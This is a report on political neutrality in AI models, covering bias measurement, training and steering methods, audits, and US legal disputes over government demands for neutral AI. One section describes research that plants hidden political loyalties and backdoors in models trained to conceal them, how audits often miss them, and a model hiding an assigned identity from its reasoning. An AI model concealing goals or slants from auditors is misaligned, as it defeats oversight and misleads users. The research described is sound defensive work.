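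Fisher and colleagues' own test illustrates the theoretical argument, perhaps unintentionally. They decided in advance that questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, which they considered too cautious. Someone who rejects one of those rights might call Claude's answers the neutral ones.

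Phan and colleagues reply persuasively that neutrality does not require a neutral point. They treat bias as inconsistency, so a person who dislikes all animals is not biased against cats. A developer can check whether a model applies the same tone, scrutiny and effort to matched subjects on the left and right, and can train it to do so. They conclude that political bias in LLMs "is tractable". Fisher and colleagues accept that a narrower neutrality may be possible for people who already agree on values such as tolerance.

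The reply refutes the claim that nobody can measure neutrality, but someone still has to decide which subjects are equivalent. Phan and colleagues' 50 pairs include "Pro-Choice" and "Pro-Life", a pairing few people would dispute, but also "Empathy" and "Logic", and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker and the far-right streamer Nick Fuentes. A reader who thinks one member of a pair deserves harsher criticism will see equal criticism as slanted. None of the pairs concerns climate change, so the test provides little evidence about cases where truth and neutrality conflict.

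The two groups disagree less than this suggests, since both think developers can make models more even-handed and neither promises perfection. An agency can therefore test a model for even-handedness, but it cannot certify that the model is neutral in every sense.

### Written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's first, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. Its section "Seek the truth together" makes objectivity the default. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, developers may override that default but may not deliberately deceive people. A developer could therefore build a partisan tool on OpenAI's model without breaking the rule on objectivity.

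*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training to help produce synthetic data (examples written by a model) and to help rank possible answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). A principle in the document can therefore affect Claude's answers even when the document is not part of the conversation.

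The wording of such rules can leave the hardest decision to the model. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". This fits abortion well, but for climate change the model first has to judge whether the disagreement is reasonable, and the rule gives no criteria for that. The effect of written rules alone is also hard to measure, because companies tend to change their rules, training data and models together.

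### Training on balanced answers

The simplest training method uses pairs of answers to the same request, one balanced and one slanted. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, scores each answer by how much more likely it has become during training:

score = β × ln(new probability ÷ original probability)

It then adjusts the model so that the balanced answer scores higher than the slanted one. This removes the need for a separate reward model. As in the earlier human ratings example, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

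Panchagnula and colleagues tried DPO on their five models. Before training, the models' summaries averaged 4.24 out of 5 for neutrality with neutral instructions and 1.72 with partisan instructions. (The paper's text gives 2.14 for the partisan average, which does not match its scores for the individual models.) After training, summaries written under partisan instructions averaged 3.98. Resistance to partisan instructions is useful when an official wants a fair summary, but it could get in the way when someone legitimately asks for the case for one side.

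Phan and colleagues tried to improve balance without losing helpfulness. Their method, political consistency training, works as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, to serve as reference points.
2. The model in training writes its own answer.
3. Gemini rates that answer from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), and a 3 earns the highest reward. The training software multiplies this reward by another for helpfulness.
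4. On a separate set of requests, Gemini rates only how directly and thoughtfully the model helps.
5. An algorithm adjusts the model to earn higher rewards.

Because the third step multiplies the two rewards, the model can't score well by saying nothing. If each reward ran from 0 to 1 and the software added them, a perfectly balanced but useless answer would score as high as a helpful but slanted one. Multiplying them gives the useless answer a score of zero.

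Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 requests to train Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba. Its score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5, which did the grading, scored 38.0% on framing. The comparison favors Qwen3-14B because it was trained for this goal and the other models were not.

The method also relies on a neutral point, which the consistency argument was supposed to avoid, because it gives the highest reward to an answer halfway between Gemini's two reference answers. If Gemini wrote a fair left-leaning answer and a caricature of the right-leaning one, the halfway point would be in the wrong place. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also say that their method maintains consensus positions, but neither of their two scores directly measures whether an answer is true.

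### Instructions, viewpoints and citations

Adding a system prompt takes much less work than retraining a model. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's consumer app. The instructions raised consistent framing from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, so their average barely changed.

More encouragingly, instructions to be neutral improved people's ratings in the Stanford and Dartmouth study and also helped with summaries. Panchagnula and colleagues told their models to identify the policy under debate, list the arguments for and against it, plan a neutral opening and commit to a neutral summary. With these steps, summaries written under partisan instructions averaged 4.16 for neutrality, slightly higher than after DPO.

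The type of request probably explains much of the difference. Phan and colleagues asked for one-sided material, such as an argument that socialism is bad, which is less useful if the model adds the other side. A summary has to be faithful to its source text, so balance does little to reduce its usefulness. An agency should therefore test its instructions on the kind of work it does.

Models easily learn to show several viewpoints. GPT-4o did so on 99.3% of political opinion questions in a test by Fisher and colleagues, although GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time. This method suits abortion better than climate change. Fisher and colleagues note that even their own decision chart is difficult to apply to the question of whether humans cause climate change, because people interpret its steps differently.

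Citations let an official check a claim, but they do not make an answer balanced. A model can cite only accurate studies and still choose them all from one side, which Phan and colleagues call "selective sourcing". None of these experiments measured how much citations reduce slant. Citations probably help most with false statements, which a reader can compare with the source, and least with omissions.

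### Adjusting a model's internal activity

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) explains how to find the part of this activity associated with bias. The researchers ran neutral and biased sentences through GPT-2 large, an early model, and recorded the activations. They then subtracted one average from the other:

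steering vector = average for neutral sentences − average for biased sentences

While the model writes, software adds this vector to the activations at a chosen layer, multiplied by a number that sets the strength.

*Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) applies this idea to political slant, using statements from the political compass test. The researchers reduced the slant while preserving answer quality, but they chose the layer and strength by hand. They also measured bias with keyword lists, which can miss subtle framing.

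*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) extends the method across languages and defines improvement as the fall in the size of the bias score, regardless of whether the score is left or right. A model that moved from −6 to +2 would improve by 4 points, the same as one that moved from −6 to −2, even though the first had switched sides. The study's quality check covers length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so it would not show whether steering had weakened an accurate statement that one party favours.

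Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity. An agency could steer an open-weight model running on its own computers, but usually not a closed model accessed through a vendor.

### Do the gains carry over to other topics?

Phan and colleagues provide the best evidence of wider gains. They tested their trained model on tasks unlike those it was trained on, and its even-handedness score on Anthropic's public set of mirrored requests rose from 82% to 98%.

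They also had the model choose between outcomes that affected different groups of people to estimate how much it valued each group's lives. Before training, its valuations of four racial groups differed from its valuation of white people by an average factor of about 38. Training cut this to about 3.3, which is still far from equal.

The model's policy preferences changed less. On a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. A model can therefore treat opposing requests much more evenly and still prefer one side's policies when it has to choose.

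These tests used single requests, mostly on American politics, and one small model. They do not show whether the gains would last through a long argument, where models in Vetto's benchmark often drifted towards the user's opinion. The evidence for steering is even narrower, because it comes largely from the same questionnaire used to create the steering vectors.

### Publishing instructions and detecting changes

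Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders read the instructions behind an answer, and a change log lets them match new behaviour to a dated change. A log is most useful when it includes the exact text of each change. OpenAI's August entry lists the main revisions to the Model Spec but also mentions "a few other small changes and copy edits", so readers have to compare the two versions to find every change.

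Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on separate dimensions, such as economic and social issues, along with likely sources of bias. They want different labels for different countries and languages, since a model's slant can vary between them. An agency could use the label to rule out a model for a particular job, but people would first have to agree on what it should measure.

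Publishing rules also lets outside auditors check whether a model follows them. *SpecEval* (2025) compares a developer's rules with its model's answers and with the model's own judgments of whether answers follow the rules. A mismatch can show that the model doesn't behave as its developer promised, even if people disagree about what neutrality means, but this method can't detect a slant that the rules permit.

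Companies do not always publish the instructions that shape a model's answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, note that the prompt behind Grok's "white genocide" replies never became public. They propose a way to detect changes to unpublished instructions from a model's answers alone. An auditor asks the model the same open-ended questions on two occasions, repeating each question several times. Software converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each batch and measures how similar the averages are. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the batches. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce batches at least as different as the original ones, the test flags a change.

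In one experiment, the researchers added a belief in a conspiracy theory to the system prompt and told the model not to mention it. They then asked only general political questions. Across three models, the test detected 185 of 186 altered prompts and wrongly flagged 2 of 114 unaltered ones. It also detected the change in all 37 comparisons where they had added a conservative Christian worldview to Grok 4's long, published prompt.

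Someone who had saved enough answers from America.gov's first day could have used this test to check whether the next day's refusals were random variation. But the test cannot show who made a change or whether the change was political. Even a spelling mistake in a system prompt can trigger it. It also needs a baseline from before the change, so it would miss a slant that was present at launch.

### Searching for a hidden slant

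Researchers test whether auditors can detect a deliberately hidden slant by planting slants in models and then trying to find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and scepticism towards laws regulating AI. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

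The investigator guessed correctly in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. In one set of models sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the slant in 1 of 16 attempts through ordinary conversation, and in 15 of 16 with either of two tools. The hardest models to audit had learned from sample conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, and no tool helped much.

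Hidden loyalties that appear only in narrow circumstances are even harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician in certain situations and behave normally otherwise. Five standard ways of probing a model's answers found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then none worked more than 17% of the time. Checking the training data was more effective, as another model could pick out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although it made more mistakes as they became rarer.

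Two other checks a buyer might rely on can also fail. The first is testing the model's general ability. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers planted bias by training models on harmless-looking text, and scores on reasoning and coding tests typically changed by no more than 0.1 points. But in one case, which linked social class with laziness, the share of biased answers rose from 18.8% to about 80%.

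The other check is to read the model's written reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) instructed a model to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican and to hide that identity. The model stopped mentioning the identity in its reasoning, but it still agreed with statements 14.5 points more often as a Democrat, and 23.4 points more often as a Republican, than with no assigned identity.

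Auditors can detect bias better when they have access to earlier versions of a model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares a model with the base version it was built from to find tasks on which the two behave differently. In tests on more than 200 models, the method found planted bias and raised few false alarms on clean models. But it sometimes flagged words that a model had picked up from harmless training, and the researchers warn that such changes are hard to tell apart from planted bias.

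### Why answers rarely prove intent

The order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, but a slanted answer is weak evidence of intent because accidental slant is so common. Suppose one developer in ten has deliberately slanted its model to the left. A test finds a left lean in 90% of those models and in 60% of the others, which picked it up from web text or raters. Out of 100 models, the test would flag 9 deliberate cases and 54 accidental ones, so only one in seven flagged models would be deliberately slanted.

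Suppose that investigators also find an internal message asking engineers to favour one party, and that such a message is 50 times as likely to exist if the slant is deliberate. The odds of intent rise from 1:6 to 50:6, a probability of about 89%. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why one document can be stronger evidence of intent than thousands of additional test questions. Extra questions mostly confirm that the slant exists, while the main doubt is whether it is deliberate.

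A clean test result also doesn't rule out intent, since such tests failed to detect the loyalties Lamerton and Roger planted. A federal agency may have little other evidence, because OMB's list of required documents doesn't include the training data or the base model. A rule that doesn't depend on intent, like the Energy Department's clause, is much easier to enforce with paired prompts.

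## When does a government's demand for neutral AI become censorship?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what governments, but not private companies, may do to speech. xAI therefore didn't violate it when its instructions moved many of Grok's answers to the right, but a federal official who forced xAI to move them back might. The government has wide freedom in choosing what to buy, and much less when it threatens a company or punishes it for its opinions. The rules on "woke" AI are purchasing rules, so they have a good chance of being upheld in court, but officials could still use them unlawfully.

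### The case for the purchasing rules

An agency that buys a model to summarise public comments can insist that the summaries include both sides, just as it can insist on accurate translations from a translator it hires. In the 2025 order, Trump said he did not want to regulate models sold to private customers. A developer that dislikes the terms can turn down the sale and keep selling the same model to everyone else.

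A developer can also meet much of the order by disclosing its instructions or test results. Hickok criticises OMB's version of the rules because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". These are weaknesses if the aim is to protect the public from slanted models, but they would help the government in court, because a company that can comply largely by handing over documents keeps most of its control over what its model writes.

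The Supreme Court has allowed the government to attach restrictions to its funding. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), doctors and clinics challenged rules that barred federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. The Court upheld the rules 5 to 4, reasoning that the government may pay for one activity without paying for the alternative, and that the clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programmes without federal money. By the same reasoning, an agency could buy a model that gives no verdict on abortion and leave the developer free to sell one that does elsewhere.

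*National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) concerned vaguer terms. Congress had told the endowment, which funds artists, to consider "general standards of decency and respect" for Americans' diverse beliefs. Four performance artists argued that the wording was too vague and invited officials to reject unpopular views. The Court upheld it 8 to 1, partly because the government can be less precise when it awards funding than when it makes rules everyone must obey. A phrase such as "neutral, nonpartisan tools" is arguably no vaguer than "decency". But Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned in the majority opinion that the case would be different if officials used subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured viewpoints.

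The government's position is strongest when an agency publishes a model's answers as its own. Officials decide what appears on a government website, so a court would probably treat the answers on America.gov, including refusals to discuss the 2020 election, as the government's own speech. A user may reasonably object to such a refusal, but probably has no constitutional right to a different answer.

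### The case against them

Trump called for neutrality in the order but named only one ideology, DEI, as an example of a dogma. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that favour one side of a debate, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination. A vendor could reasonably fear trouble if its model explained unconscious bias sympathetically, but not if it made an equally sympathetic case against DEI programmes. The government could answer that DEI is only an example, that the ban covers every kind of dogma, and that the rules in *Rust* survived even though they openly preferred one side. The objection therefore has limited force as long as the preference applies only to the government's own purchases.

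Uneven enforcement would strengthen the argument that a neutrality requirement is censorship. Hickok's organisation was part of a coalition that warned OMB that Grok violated the White House's own requirements. The coalition cited responses containing claims about "white genocide" and apparent scepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The administration kept expanding Grok's use. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". If an agency later dropped a rival model for leaning left, its developer could point to Grok as evidence that officials were punishing a viewpoint. The government might have other reasons for keeping Grok, including its price of 42 cents per agency.

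Vague terms can also lead vendors to censor themselves. Suppose an official asks a model why Black women in the United States die more often from pregnancy-related causes than white women. Researchers have studied discrimination in medical care as one possible cause, alongside chronic illness and access to hospitals. The truth-seeking principle seems to require the model to mention this research. But the order's definition of DEI includes the concept of systemic racism, so a cautious vendor might train its model to leave out discrimination as a possible cause. No official would have demanded the omission, so a court would have no decision to review.

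*Finley* is a weaker precedent here because AI vendors face much heavier consequences. A vendor that misjudges what "neutral" means could owe decommissioning costs and, at least in principle, face a fraud claim, whereas an artist who misjudged what the National Endowment for the Arts considered decent lost a grant. A court should therefore be less willing to tolerate vague wording for AI vendors.

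### When a contract reaches too far

An unconstitutional condition is a term attached to a government benefit or contract that makes the recipient give up a constitutional right. The leading modern case on speech is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad, but only to organisations with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that adopting the policy would make it harder to work with the sex workers they were trying to help.

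The Court struck down the requirement by 6 to 2. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished terms that define what the government is paying for from terms that use the money to control speech outside the programme. Congress could refuse to fund the promotion of prostitution, but it could not make an organisation adopt the government's opinion, because the organisation could not hold that opinion only while spending federal money.

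A developer that sells one general-purpose model to everyone could make a similar argument. To satisfy an agency, it might have to change the model's training, which would also affect every private user. The government would in effect be using a contract to change answers that the contract doesn't cover.

How far this argument goes depends on whether the developer can make a separate version for the government. Large developers sometimes can. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises court papers from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which describe Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users with different safeguards from the commercial version. When the ordinary Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to make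 it usable for the agency's work. Writing a system prompt for one agency costs even less than making a separate model and affects nobody else. Separate versions resemble the separate programmes in *Rust*. A small developer may be unable to afford a second round of training, but a court could treat its decision to sell only one version as a business choice.

The argument is weaker against the contract language now in use than against the original order. GSA's final clause does not single out DEI, and it mostly requires reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. A developer does not have to profess any belief to meet it. The clause does mention training, so it could still affect private customers, but a developer would struggle to argue that making a model more accurate suppresses its viewpoint. The Energy Department's clause is more vulnerable to the argument because it still demands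 neutrality, although it applies to the system the department buys and names no ideology.

The main issue still open to challenge is how officials use GSA's powers to test and suspend models. The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could cover almost any political statement an official dislikes. If an agency tested two models, found equally strong slants in opposite directions, and suspended only the one that leaned left, the suspension might be unconstitutional even if the clause is lawful as written.

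Companies also keep their right to speak when they contract with the government. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish haulier in Kansas lost his county contract after criticising the county's governing board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, although judges must weigh their rights against the government's interests as a customer. If an official suspended a model because its developer's chief executive had criticised the president, a broad right to suspend the model would therefore be a poor defence.

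### Pressure without a contract

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to suppress or change speech. The classic case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. The commission had no power to ban a book, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

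The Court unanimously applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court let the case proceed, holding that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but may not use threats to suppress speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, judges consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

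Victims of jawboning can find it hard to get their cases heard. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that they had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that the officials' pressure caused particular removals or was likely to cause more. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts. The majority did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

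Chatbot users would probably find it even harder than social media users to prove that government pressure changed what they see. A person whose post disappears knows what the platform removed, but a chatbot user who gets a bland answer may never learn that the model used to give a different one. An auditor could detect the change by comparing saved answers, but could not tell from them whether an official had asked for it.

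### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether an LLM's output is protected speech. The closest guidance comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. It added that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". If that principle applies to chatbots, no government could require all private models to be politically neutral.

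The First Amendment may not fully protect a chatbot's answers. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides which ones qualify. The same question arises with nearly every sentence a chatbot writes, because nobody at the company has read or approved it.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother had sued Character.AI after her son exchanged messages with one of its chatbots and then killed himself. Conway declined to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. She left the question open for a later stage, but the case settled before the court answered it.

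Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that Conway's doubt was a mistake. He relies mainly on users' right to receive information, which applies even when the source has no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign political propaganda unless the recipient asked for it. He adds that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set goals for a model's behaviour and build filters. He warns that if none of this were protected, a state could require a model to treat DEI as "a toxic ideology". Barthold is an advocate who wrote the essay while at the think tank TechFreedom and has since joined NetChoice, the technology trade group that brought the *Moody* case.

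At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a narrower view. She argued that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not, and that it will be difficult to tell the two apart. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology agreed with Barthold that users have significant rights, but stressed that those rights have limits and that courts still have to work out who is responsible when a chatbot causes harm.

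Under Iorio's distinction, a developer makes something close to a newspaper's editorial choice when it deliberately gives its model a political outlook, but not when the model absorbs that outlook from web text. Trump's 2025 order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, so it targets the kind of slant with the strongest claim to protection. This matters little while the government is only deciding what to buy, but it would be a serious problem for a law that imposed the same ban on private sales.

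Users' rights offer a simpler basis for protection because they don't depend on the developer's intent. A reader has the same interest in an uncensored answer whether its outlook came from an engineer or from Reddit. Courts would still need to leave room for ordinary laws on fraud and dangerous products, which most chatbot lawsuits have involved.

### Missouri's letters about Trump

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers on President Trump. Someone had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and some had put Trump last. Bailey suggested that such answers might violate Missouri's consumer-protection law and might cause the companies to lose their legal immunity for content that other people post. He demanded internal records about the chatbots' design.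 Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

Missouri was not buying anything, so Bailey cannot rely on *Rust* and *Finley*. Under the *Vullo* test, the letters look coercive. An attorney general can investigate and sue companies, and Bailey named both the law they might have broken and the protection they might lose, so the companies probably read the letters as threats.

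Bailey's best defence is that states may punish deceptive advertising. If a company promised customers a politically neutral chatbot while secretly instructing it to attack Trump, he would have a legitimate reason to ask for documents. But a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, and the question forced the chatbots to choose an order, so one unflattering answer is weak evidence of a secret instruction.

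The threat about immunity was also weak. Section 230, the federal law in question, does not require a company to be politically neutral. It covers information that someone else provides, so it may not protect text that a company's own model writes. If it doesn't, the companies had less immunity to lose than Bailey implied. A weak threat can still work, because a company may find it cheaper to make its chatbot refuse questions about Trump than to fight an investigation.

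The companies would get into court more easily than the users in *Murthy* because the letters named them. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general from enforcing a demand for documents against Media Matters, a liberal watchdog. The court found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The companies would still have to persuade a judge that their chatbots' answers were protected speech, as Media Matters' articles plainly were.

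Missouri had led the *Murthy* case, in which it accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to censor their users. Bailey presented the two efforts as consistent because he regarded the chatbots' answers as another form of bias by technology companies. But the First Amendment bars an attorney general from using threats to correct a company's slant, even if the company is biased.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

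The largest American dispute between an AI developer and the government was about how the Pentagon could use a model, not about political slant. Since 2024, defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

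Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct lethal weapons by itself, and that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied that no vendor would hold "veto power" over the department. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore more about who would set the limits than about what the Pentagon planned to do.

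On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

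Hegseth formalised the designation on March 3 under two laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei draft contract terms, saying the two sides were "very close".

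Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the two laws send challenges to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. In her ruling, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and choose another vendor. She had to decide whether the government broke the law by going further.

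Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. A company claiming retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin found all three, relying heavily on the officials' own words. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms in private. She rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for about two years without anyone calling Anthropic a risk, and officials first raised the idea after the dispute became public.

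She also found the security rationale weak. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a deployed model. The government argued instead that a future version might contain something hard to detect. That worry is reasonable for any model, since auditors often miss deliberately hidden behaviour, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

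The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on September 25. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a two-judge majority that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech.

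The courts differed partly because they were considering different laws. The law Lin applied covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person". The judges were also reviewing different measures. Anthropic's refusal to sell on the Pentagon's terms could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying, but not why the National Endowment for the Arts had to stop too, or why a defence contractor could not use Claude for unrelated work.

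The rulings are hard to reconcile on motive, though, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) distinguishes refusal from speech. A company that refuses to take part in something has not necessarily spoken, so punishing the refusal does not always violate the First Amendment. But Trump's and Hegseth's attacks on the company's "woke" politics and "sanctimonious rhetoric" suggest that they were also punishing what it expressed. The two motives are difficult to separate because Anthropic refused and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement. The sweeping bans look much more like punishment than caution, while the evidence about the narrower exclusion is more evenly balanced.

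This was the position at the start of December 2026:

| Measure | Whom it restricted | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | All federal agencies | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order of February 27 | Every company doing business with the military | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under the "adversary" law | Suppliers to national security systems | Lin found it unlawful |
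| Exclusion under the "any person" law | The Pentagon and contractors supplying its systems | D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has requested a rehearing |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch, which is a small number to forecast from.

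### What the dispute means for neutrality rules

Neither court decided whether the government may demand a politically neutral model. Lin did not rule on Anthropic's claim of viewpoint discrimination, and her retaliation ruling rests on Amodei's public statements, so it does not settle whether Claude's own answers are speech. A vendor that lost a contract because of its model's slant would have to win arguments that Anthropic did not need.

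The dispute still matters here because an official could use the same reasoning against a model's politics. Michael listed "hidden biases" among Claude's dangers, and any LLM might have some. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and that she and Katsas suggested its unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could be enough to show a risk. If distrust is enough, an official who dislikes a model's answers could call the problem a security risk and avoid giving the vendor the notice and chance to fix it that a contract might provide. The supply-chain law requires a risk of sabotage or manipulation, so an ordinary political lean should not qualify, but the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon considerable room to judge for itself.

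Other vendors have also seen how public disagreement can hurt a company's business. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A company with that fear may change its model's answers about the president without being told to, and under *Murthy* its users would find it very hard to challenge the change.

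Lin's ruling offers some protection against this, but the government has not fully accepted the principle behind it. At a hearing, its lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin wrote that earlier cases had already settled the point.

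## Which other laws and bills forbid slanted or government-dictated output?

Outside the purchasing rules, no federal law in force sets a standard for political balance in American developers' chatbots. The closest measures mostly restrict officials who pressure companies over speech, regulate AI used in hiring or lending decisions, or keep Chinese models out of government. The main exception is a proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to treat undisclosed ideological slant as deceptive to customers.

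| Measure and status in December 2026 | Who is bound | What it forbids | Who can sue | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14149 (in force) | Federal agencies and staff | Unconstitutionally restricting citizens' speech | Nobody | None for victims |
| White House recommendations of March 2026 (not enacted) | Federal agencies | Dictating what AI platforms tell people | People affected | Left to Congress |
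| Free Speech Protection Act (bill) | Federal employees and contractors | Directing platforms to censor protected speech | People affected | Court claims, penalties for officials |
| Executive Order 14365 (in force) | Federal agencies | Nothing directly; orders challenges to state AI laws | Justice Department | Rulings against state laws |
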